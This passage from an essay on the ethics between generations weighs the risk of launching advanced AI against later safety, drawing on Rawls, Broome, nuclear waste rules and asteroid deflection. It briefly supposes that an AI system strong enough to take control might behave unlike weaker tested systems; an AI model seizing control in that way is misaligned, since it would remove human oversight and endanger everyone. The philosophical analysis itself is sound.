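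*Intergenerational Discounting and Inequality* (Nesje and Piacquadio, 2026) shows how to choose an attitude to time separately from an attitude to inequality. Someone can then reject pure time preference (δ) altogether and still object strongly to an unequal division of danger.

### What could justify an unequal share?

An unequal share of the risk would be much easier to justify if the people bearing it agreed to it. Most of the people who would bear the transition risk are alive or soon will be, so many of them could be asked, which is impossible when the burden falls on the unborn. Rawls relies on imagined agreement rather than actual consent. In the example, people who did not know which of the two generations they belonged to would face an average risk of 5% with AI and 6% without it, and might choose AI for their own safety.

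Rawls thinks people should agree only to rules they could honestly keep if they turned out to be among the unlucky, so he would not decide the matter by averages. For the same reason, he expects people to reject rules that require poor generations to save at very high rates. Someone who turned out to be alive at the transition might be unable to keep an agreement to risk her life and her children's lives for strangers.

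The imagined agreement itself also has a problem. Brandstedt (2016) points out in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* that Rawls's choosers know they all live at the same time. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing the choosers decide can change that, so they have no reason to save for anyone else. Rawls first replied that the choosers care about their descendants. Later he required them to choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

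One could instead include every possible generation in the negotiation, but Brandstedt doubts that anyone can imagine bargaining over principles that decide whether the bargainers will exist. Choices about AI raise this problem because they too can determine which generations will exist. An imagined agreement may help people notice that they are favouring their own generation, but it cannot replace actual agreement from the people who would face the risk.

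Benefits to the living could also justify their share. Longer lives are the largest possible benefit, but the living might also gain from the safety of later people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on humanity continuing after us. Research into a disease that will take a century to cure would lose much of its point if nobody were alive to use the cure. Brandstedt similarly argues that people have reason to want the conditions that let their projects and values last.

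This gives the living an interest in what happens after the break-even date of 105 years, but it is not clear that this interest is worth a 10% risk of death. If the transition failed, people's projects would also end, and would do so now instead of in a few centuries. Someone who mainly wants humanity not to die out soon has reason to be cautious.

Others appeal to a debt. We received knowledge, medicine and institutions from earlier generations and cannot repay them, so perhaps we should repay later generations instead. Rawls similarly describes saving as passing on a fair equivalent of what one has received. But no earlier generation knowingly accepted a 10% risk of extinction to make us safer, so passing on a fair equivalent would not require us to accept such a risk.

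*Justice Across Generations* (Gentile and Sacconi, 2026) explains why this kind of reciprocity is hard to extend to people who never live at the same time. Within a society, people contribute partly because they expect to benefit over time. The unborn can do nothing for us, and those who died in a failed transition would get nothing back. We might also owe it to our ancestors not to destroy what they left us. That would be a reason to protect civilisation from pandemics, but equally a reason not to gamble with it.

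If the transition succeeded, later people would owe their safety to people they could not repay. In *Are inequalities between us and the dead intergenerationally unjust?*, Gosseries (2019) argues that an inequality between the living and the dead can be unjust when the dead passed on more than they had inherited, even if neither group acted unjustly. On that view, people in a safe future might benefit from an injustice that nobody could correct.

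A better justification would be that there is no safer way to protect later people. Schelling's question about better ways to help applies here, since vaccines, disease monitoring and arms control might remove part of the danger at much less risk to the living. Waiting is another alternative. If the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, these are the results for a person with 40 years left:

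| Choice | Total existential risk over the next 40 years |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% |
| Launch in 9 years | 4.7% |
| Launch in 13 years | 3.8% |
| Never launch | 3.9% |

A nine-year wait removes most of the conflict between the norms. Minimising total risk, minimising the highest risk and giving priority to the worse off then all favour AI over no AI, even with one later generation, and equality is nearly neutral. After a 13-year wait, AI adds no existential risk for the living. Many of them would still miss AI's medical benefits by waiting, though they might be willing to discuss that loss among themselves.

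If safety improves by only 5% a year, waiting never removes all of the added risk. Total risk is lowest, at about 5%, after a wait of roughly 30 years. If safety does not improve at all, waiting only makes things worse for the living. So anyone who says that the living must bear a 10% risk because there is no alternative needs to show that safety research would achieve very little and that other defences would fail.

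### Could later people pay for their own protection?

If an unequal share cannot be avoided, later people might compensate the living for it. The philosopher John Broome has developed this idea for climate change. Greenhouse gases harm people who have no say in whether others emit them, and the harm is larger than the cost of preventing it. Economists call this inefficient, meaning that some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off. Broome's *Efficiency and Future Generations* (2018) sets out the standard economic argument that a carbon price together with compensating payments could remove the inefficiency without a sacrifice from anyone, contrary to the common assumption that the present generation must make one to stop climate change.

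Suppose cutting emissions costs people now $100 and saves later people $300. People now could cut emissions and also consume $150 more by leaving their successors $150 less in other investments. Ignoring interest, people now gain $50 and their successors gain $150, even though the successors have in effect paid for their own protection. Broome and Foley (2016) propose an institution to organise this in *A World Climate Bank*, with climate bonds that would leave part of the cost to later generations as a debt.

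Broome's reason for paying people to stop harming others is partly political, since governments have been unwilling to ask their citizens for sacrifices. In a later article on carbon taxes, he argues that governments need to compensate everyone the tax would harm, because the opposition is otherwise too strong. Such payments may seem wrong, but this moral objection is weaker for AI. The living would be accepting danger to protect others, so paying them would be closer to paying extra wages to a miner or a firefighter.

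Broome recognises that the non-identity problem limits the argument even for climate change, because the usual idea of making someone better off no longer applies. *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome, 2024) says that a new definition of efficiency can rescue the argument, but that the argument then has less practical importance. AI makes this problem worse, because a failed transition would leave no later people to compare.

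Nobody can compensate people after they die, and if everyone died, there would be nobody left to pay. Any compensation would therefore have to come before the launch. This is possible in principle, because people could consume more now and leave less to their descendants, who would inherit fewer factories and roads but a safer world.

But the amounts would be enormous. At Jones's valuation, each living person would be owed about $600,000. If people normally invested a quarter of what they produced, they could stop investing and spend the money on themselves for 24 years and still not reach that sum. By then much of the economy would have worn out. A nine-year wait that cut the added risk to 0.8 percentage points would reduce the amount to about $80,000 each. That is still a lot, but a society might be able to pay it over several decades.

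Even this calculation assumes that the payment people require rises in proportion to the risk. Many people would accept $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but hardly anyone would accept $10 million to die for certain, because they would not be alive to spend it. As the risk increases, people would require more money for each additional percentage point, until no amount would be enough. That point would vary from person to person, and some might reach it well below 10%, especially if the same event would also kill their children.

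Broome's standard is that nobody should end up in a situation they like less than the original one. To meet it, a government would have to find out how much money each person would accept and pay them that amount, or leave out those who refused. It could not leave anyone out of an AI transition. Young children could not agree to a price, although they would face the danger for longer than most adults if it did not end with the launch. Parents do not normally have the right to accept money on a child's behalf in exchange for a 6% risk of the child's death.

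## How have similar trades been judged before?

Governments have had to decide how much danger people should accept today to protect people in the distant future. Nuclear waste is the clearest example. Spent fuel, the used uranium from a reactor, stays dangerous for longer than any civilisation has lasted. Countries can make it safer for distant generations, but only by handling more dangerous material now.

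### Burying spent fuel or recycling it

In *To Recycle or Not to Recycle?*, Taebi and Kloosterman (2007) compared two ways of running a nuclear industry as a question of justice between generations. In an open fuel cycle, a country uses its fuel once and then buries it. In a closed fuel cycle, operators reprocess the used fuel, chemically separating out uranium and plutonium that can go into new fuel, then seal the remaining waste in glass and bury it.

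The two kinds of waste stay dangerous for very different lengths of time. Taebi and Kloosterman measure this by radiotoxicity, the harm a material would do to someone who swallowed or inhaled it, and ask when it falls to the level of the original uranium ore:

| Treatment | Time until the waste is no more toxic than the ore |
|---|---|
| Open cycle: bury the spent fuel | about 200,000 years |
| Closed cycle: reprocess, then bury the rest | about 5,000 years |
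| Closed cycle with partitioning and transmutation | 500 to 1,000 years |

Partitioning and transmutation would separate several other long-lived elements and break them down in special reactors. The process had worked only in the laboratory when the paper was written.

Plutonium is the main reason that untreated waste stays dangerous for so long, so removing it protects later people but creates dangers now. Plutonium is extremely toxic when inhaled, and eight kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium is enough for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. It is much harder to steal and use while it is still inside spent fuel, because extracting it takes an expensive plant that few countries have. Recycling also requires more transport. The Netherlands, for example, sends its spent fuel to a plant at La Hague in France.

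Taebi and Kloosterman count everything after 50 years as long-term, but they expect the reduction in radiation risk to become noticeable only after about 5,000 years. Until then, people would live with the risks of reprocessing as well as those of the buried waste. By comparison, AI's break-even date is 105 years away if the transition risk is 10% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has argued that nuclear fuel cycles with and without recycling are equally risky overall, because recycling reduces the need for uranium mining, which carries about as much radiation risk as reprocessing. Taebi and Kloosterman doubt that this holds outside ideal conditions. They also object that it ignores who bears the risk, since a new reprocessing plant in France endangers people nearby, while the reduction in mining helps people in a country such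 as Canada.

They don't conclude that either cycle is right. They argue that supporters of the open cycle should explain why they are willing to pass all the risks of the waste to future generations for 200,000 years. Supporters of the closed cycle should explain why people today ought to accept additional risk, and show that the later reduction in risk is plausible.

Taebi and Kadak (2010), in *Intergenerational Considerations Affecting the Future of Nuclear Power*, extend the comparison to four fuel cycles: the American open cycle and three possible future ones. They list the burdens and benefits of each for present and future generations, so that decision-makers can see which trade-offs they are accepting. They suggest using the same method for other technologies.

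### Did the later protection arrive?

Recycling protects later generations only if reactors use up the plutonium. If it stays in storage, people today take on the extra danger and later generations inherit the plutonium anyway. In 2007, Taebi and Kloosterman reported that reactors were consuming only about a third of the plutonium that reprocessing plants separated. They concluded that the long-term benefits depended on using much more recycled fuel.

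That expansion has not happened. *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* (Pochon, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the world's spent fuel is reprocessed. Britain has separated about 140 tonnes of plutonium, and in January 2025 its government announced it would immobilise the remaining stock and eventually bury it instead of using it as fuel. People in Britain therefore ran the risks of separating and storing plutonium, and their descendants will still inherit it as waste.

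France is the only country that systematically recycles used nuclear fuel, but its plan is incomplete. It mostly recycles plutonium once, in ordinary reactors, because consuming it fully would take a fleet of fast reactors. Only Russia now runs large fast reactors. France built one, Superphénix, but closed it in 1997, mainly because the governing Socialists needed the support of the anti-nuclear Greens. The country now has 90 to 100 tonnes of separated plutonium and about 2,500 tonnes of used recycled fuel with no agreed destination.

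The engineers who designed these programmes understood the physics well but were wrong about what later governments would do. Supporters of the netting argument have the same problem, because AI would remove other dangers only if people used it for that purpose and kept doing so under governments that had not made the original decision.

Even a completed programme might protect later people less than the table suggests. Radiotoxicity measures how harmful waste would be inside the body, not how likely it is to get there. Pochon notes that the elements targeted by the most advanced treatments move through rock much less easily than other parts of the waste, so they add little to the risk of a leak from a deep repository. Cutting the lifetime of the waste from 5,000 years to 1,000 could therefore save few lives, even if it were an impressive technical achievement.

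The near-term danger has also been smaller than many people feared. Pochon finds that countries seeking nuclear weapons have mostly built their own facilities, and have not diverted plutonium from civilian plants under international inspection. This is reassuring, but a few decades without a theft is weak evidence when a single theft could do serious harm. Newer methods might reduce the danger further. Pyro-processing, for example, uses heat and electricity to leave the plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements, which makes it less useful for weapons, but nobody has tried it on an industrial scale.

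Views about future generations have had little influence on most countries' choices about nuclear fuel. Pochon thinks the main obstacle to recycling has been its cost. At current uranium prices, a fully closed fuel cycle would make nuclear electricity roughly 3% to 10% more expensive. France and Japan took up reprocessing largely for energy security, and the United States turned against it in 1976 over weapons proliferation and cost. So there is a well-developed argument about nuclear fuel and risk between generations, but there are hardly any examples of a country accepting danger mainly for the sake of people thousands of years away.

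### Official rules on passing danger forward

Officials wrote rules for nuclear waste while philosophers still disagreed about how to judge such trades. The best-known rule comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Principles of Radioactive Waste Management* (1995), which require countries to manage waste so that it "will not impose undue burdens on future generations", because a generation that benefits from an activity should deal with the waste it produces. In its more recent guide, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety in Radioactive Waste Management*, the agency says the generations producing the waste must find safe and practicable long-term solutions for it.

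The hardest question is what counts as an "undue" burden, and the rule leaves it open. Someone could argue that 200,000 years of dangerous waste is an undue burden, or that a sealed repository half a kilometre underground is hardly a burden at all. The rule also does not specify how much extra danger people today should accept to reduce the burden.

The agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* have since replaced the 1995 principles. According to an overview by Tokai University (2024), the new principles require countries to protect future generations without relying on those generations to take significant protective measures. They also forbid exposing any individual to an unacceptable risk, even if the activity is justified overall and its operators have reduced the risk as far as they reasonably can. This second requirement limits netting, because a favourable total does not justify an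 unacceptable risk to one person.

American officials asked more directly how to compare people now with people later. The Department of Energy, which had to clean up decades of waste from making nuclear weapons, wanted to know how to weigh risks two or four generations ahead against risks 500 or 1,000 years ahead. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Deciding for the Future* (1997) answered with four principles:

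- Every generation is a trustee for the interests of later ones.
- No generation should deprive later ones of the opportunity for a quality of life comparable to its own.
- Each generation's main obligation is to the living and the next generations, and near-term concrete hazards take priority over long-term hypothetical ones.
- Nobody should take actions that realistically threaten irreversible or catastrophic harm without a compelling need to benefit current or future generations.

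The panel gave the example of workers cleaning up a contaminated site, where the known risk to the workers may deserve more weight than a speculative risk that someone will be exposed many generations later. It added that concern for the future does not entitle anyone to treat people alive now unjustly. If each generation leaves the next with the skills and resources to handle its problems, distant generations will have help from people closer to them in time.

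The panel recognised that a policy of always dealing with the nearest danger would neglect "time bombs", risks that spare the next few generations but badly harm later ones. The fourth principle is meant to prevent this. In 1957, a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded near Chelyabinsk in Russia, contaminating more than 1,000 square kilometres and forcing about 10,000 people to leave. The panel thought that a plausible threat of another such disaster, even in the far future, should count against storing liquid waste near the surface, however cheap that was.

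The third principle ranks *concrete* hazards above *hypothetical* ones as well as near ones above far ones, so it doesn't simply put the safety of the living first, as someone quoting it against the netting argument might claim. An AI catastrophe is near but hypothetical, and the engineered pandemics that AI might prevent are, for the most part, hypothetical too. The fourth principle fits AI better. Launching a superintelligence would plainly threaten irreversible catastrophe, so its supporters would have to show a compelling need for it. They could cite the protection of later generations, since the panel explicitly allowed benefits to the future to count. But the panel also advised deferring significant irreversible decisions when little would be lost by waiting, so supporters would also have to show that much would be lost.

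### Two radiation limits for Yucca Mountain

American regulators eventually quantified the protection they owed to distant generations. The government had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent nuclear waste repository, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide how much radiation to allow to reach people living nearby. In 2001 it set a limit that applied only for the first 10,000 years. A court rejected that cut-off in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences, whose advice the EPA had to follow, had not recommended it.

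The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) extended the rule to a million years. The most exposed people may receive at most 0.15 millisieverts a year from the repository for the first 10,000 years, and 1 millisievert a year after that, nearly seven times as much. The agency had first proposed 3.5 millisieverts for the later period, based on natural background radiation, but dropped it after many objections. The two limits in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual-Protection Standard* (2008) were still in force in August 2026, although the Obama administration had stopped work on the repository.

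The EPA argued that nobody can predict a repository's behaviour so precisely over hundreds of thousands of years, not that later people matter less. In its test calculations, the range of plausible doses grew about a hundredfold between year 10,000 and the time of the highest dose. It also noted that international bodies today accept 1 millisievert a year as the overall limit for the public. The National Academy of Sciences had written that a single limit for all time would be consistent with fairness between generations, but that the choice was "a matter for social judgment".

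The argument from uncertainty is not very convincing. If nobody knows how much radiation will escape, the dose could be much higher or much lower than expected, which is no reason to permit a higher dose. The comparison with today's overall limit is a better argument, because it means that even people 500,000 years from now should be about as safe as the law requires people to be today.

That is remarkable concern for people so far away. If the looser limit did reflect a lower weight on later lives, a weight of about one-seventh after 10,000 years would imply a discount rate of only 0.02% a year. At that rate of pure time preference, and with a background hazard of 0.1%, the break-even risk for AI would be 84%. At 0.5%, the median answer among economists, it would be 17%.

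The 84% does not amount to official support for gambling on AI, though, because the Yucca Mountain rule only limits the harm that people today may cause to their successors. It does not require people today to endanger themselves to protect their successors from other harms, a duty that most people accept less readily.

On the usual assumption that each sievert of radiation adds about a 5% risk of fatal cancer, a person exposed to the limit of 1 millisievert a year for 80 years would have an added risk of about 0.4%. A 10% transition risk is 25 times as large. But a background hazard of 0.1% a year gives a person born later a 7.7% risk over 80 years, which is also far above 0.4%. A regulator who applied nuclear standards to existential risk would have to reject both building AI and leaving the background hazard alone.

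### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Asteroid defence is more like AI in that the protective technology could itself cause a global catastrophe. Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that this danger could be greater than the one the technology was meant to prevent.

They estimated that an asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres across would hit with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end farming and probably kill over a billion people. Such impacts happen once every few hundred thousand years, which averages out to about 3,000 deaths a year, compared with 3 million a year from tobacco when they wrote. They put the odds against discovering an asteroid on such a course during the twenty-first century at 5,000 to 1. They accepted that the possible end of civilisation belongs in a different category from tobacco, but pointed out that pandemics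 and other improbable disasters belong there too.

The leading proposal at the time was to deflect an approaching asteroid with a series of nuclear explosions. They argued that anyone who could do that could also push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. An asteroid called 1991 OA will pass close enough in 2070 for explosions totalling about 60 megatons to turn it into a weapon. Among the hundred or so large asteroids known in 1994, such an opportunity would arise only about once a century. But astronomers wanted to find all of the roughly 2,000 that probably existed, and with a full catalogue an attacker might have to wait only a few years for a suitable one.

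Sagan and Ostro did not think deterrence would always prevent this. They doubted that the threat of retaliation would have stopped Hitler from using nuclear weapons, since in 1945 he ordered the destruction of what Germans themselves needed to survive. They gave no figure for the chance of misuse, calling it unknown but probably much higher than the chance of a natural impact. If the technology carried more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of causing a disaster of the same size, humanity would be safer without it.

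This case has no break-even date. Misuse and natural impacts are both state risks: the risk of impacts is always present, and the risk of misuse lasts as long as somebody has the technology. If the risk of misuse is larger than the risk of impacts, every generation is less safe with the technology than without it. AI would also have no break-even date if it left behind a yearly hazard as large as the one it removed.

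Sagan and Ostro recommended looking for asteroids first. Six telescopes could find more than 95% of the large ones within 30 years for about $300 million, and governments could postpone developing the means to deflect them until astronomers found one on a collision course. Since the warning would probably come decades ahead, they thought governments would lose "almost nothing" by waiting. Comets from the outer solar system are the main exception, because there might be only a few months' warning. They account for as much as a quarter of the danger, or about 1 in 20,000 per century, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them was unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks.

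### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

The charity Founders Pledge published a detailed reply, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSBs are small solar system bodies, such as asteroids and comets). The paper argues that asteroids make poor weapons. An asteroid would take months to arrive, and the political dispute behind the attack might have changed completely by then. It cannot be reused, and a large one would devastate the whole planet, including the attacker's own country. States that want to threaten their enemies already have nuclear weapons, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find engineered diseases much cheaper.

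The reply also argues that the technology favours defence. A defender only has to make an asteroid miss the Earth, and almost any push will do that if it comes early enough. An attacker has to hit a small target from a great distance, and the defender can then push the asteroid away again. Sagan and Ostro had recognised that aiming at the Earth is harder than aiming away from it, but did not think it was many times harder.

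The reply is persuasive about the motives of states, despite its caveat that militaries have sometimes developed weapons of mass destruction with no clear use, such as the Soviet Union's biological weapons. Its best point about madmen, who worried Sagan and Ostro most, is that they have easier ways to cause destruction. This weakens the case against asteroid defence, but it is hardly reassuring in general. It also shows that a netting calculation should measure how much *additional* danger a technology creates in a world that already contains other dangerous technologies. An AI system that helped terrorists make a weapon would add less danger if they could have made the weapon without it.

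In *Enabling planetary defense*, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin write that practical constraints have mostly discredited the fear of asteroid weapons. They worry more about mistakes. A badly judged push could send an asteroid through a small region of space where the Earth's gravity would bring it back for a later collision. The push could also move the point of impact from one country to another. A UN-endorsed advisory group of space agencies calls shifting risk between regions "extremely problematic", even though a deflection that does this might reduce the danger to humanity as a whole.

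### What governments did

What has happened since partly matches Sagan and Ostro's advice. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids, and Kendal and colleagues report that surveys show none wider than a kilometre on course to hit the Earth in the next century. No country has built the standing fleet of nuclear-armed rockets that Sagan and Ostro feared.

Space agencies, however, began testing deflection before any threat appeared. On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft weighing about 600 kilograms into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, the impact shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by 32 minutes. NASA chose a pair of asteroids so it could measure the effect without risking a change in their path around the Sun. The test used no nuclear explosives, although Kendal and colleagues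 say most experts still regard these as the only available defence against very large asteroids or those discovered at short notice.

The political arrangements have developed more slowly. In December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that initially seemed to have a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The possible impact sites included part of India. Two UN-endorsed groups, one for warnings and one for planning missions, began work, but neither could order anyone to act. Kendal and colleagues describe what the public saw as "the activation of a plan to make a plan". Better observations soon ruled out the collision.

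Monitoring also has a gap because surveys, according to Nautilus, are designed to discover new asteroids, not to check whether anyone has moved one of the roughly 30,000 that astronomers had already catalogued. This matters little while only a few space agencies can move an asteroid, but it would matter more if companies began bringing asteroids closer to Earth to mine them.

### How far do these cases resemble AI?

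In all three cases, people can reduce a lasting danger by taking on a new one, and nobody can calculate the new one reliably. They differ in several ways that affect the verdict:

| | Recycling nuclear fuel | Deflecting asteroids | Building advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of the new danger | Theft of plutonium for a bomb, or a serious accident | An impact that kills over a billion people | Human extinction |
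| Can people change course afterwards? | Yes, by closing the plants | Usually, by abandoning the technology | Not after a failed transition |
| Other benefits to the living | More energy from the same uranium | Few so far | Possibly wealth and much longer lives |
| Main cost of waiting | Storing the spent fuel | A very small risk of an impact | Background hazard and deaths from ageing |

The nuclear and AI cases differ in who would be harmed by a failure, as well as in how many people would die. An explosion at a reprocessing plant would harm the people around it, but people in 5,000 years would still exist and might still benefit from safer waste. A failed AI transition would also mean that the later generations it was supposed to protect would never exist. The nuclear case is therefore a purer example of one generation bearing a risk for another, but it gives less guidance about a gamble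 in which the later people's existence is also at stake.

People have also learned from mistakes with nuclear fuel. A burst pipe at Britain's Sellafield reprocessing plant in 2005 revealed serious safety problems and closed it for about two years, and the government later ended reprocessing there. NASA could practise on an asteroid that threatened nobody. Developers can test AI systems too, but a system weak enough to test safely may not behave like one strong enough to take control. Relying on correcting errors afterwards suits AI only until an error would be permanent.

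The IAEA's rule gives people alive today some reason to accept a burden, because they used the electricity and should deal with the waste. That reasoning applies only partly to AI, since they are responsible for some of the background hazard but not for weapons that later generations will invent.

AI is harder to judge by these precedents because people alive today could gain much more from it. Recycled fuel and asteroid defence offer them fairly little, so it is easier to isolate the question of what they owe later generations. A person who hoped to live for centuries might accept the AI transition for selfish reasons, without considering later generations. Neither precedent helps us judge whether that hope is realistic, or whether it justifies exposing people who do not share it to the risks.

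Waiting has much smaller downsides in the two earlier cases. Operators can keep spent fuel in pools or casks for 30 to 50 years while it cools and becomes less radioactive, and they can still recycle it later. A decade without asteroid defence carries at most a 0.002% chance of a major impact. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, a decade without AI carries about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, 500 times as high, and many people alive today would die of old age in the meantime. The case for delaying AI therefore needs evidence that safety research is making real progress, whereas Sagan and Ostro could recommend waiting without knowing how much safer asteroid defence would become.

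Restraint was also easier because hardly anyone stood to gain by going first. Recycling fuel was usually more expensive than burying it, and the space agencies' planning group has complained that no country seems willing to take responsibility for asteroid defence. AI companies and their governments expect large profits and military advantages from building advanced systems before their rivals, so they are likely to find the netting argument convenient whether or not it is correct.
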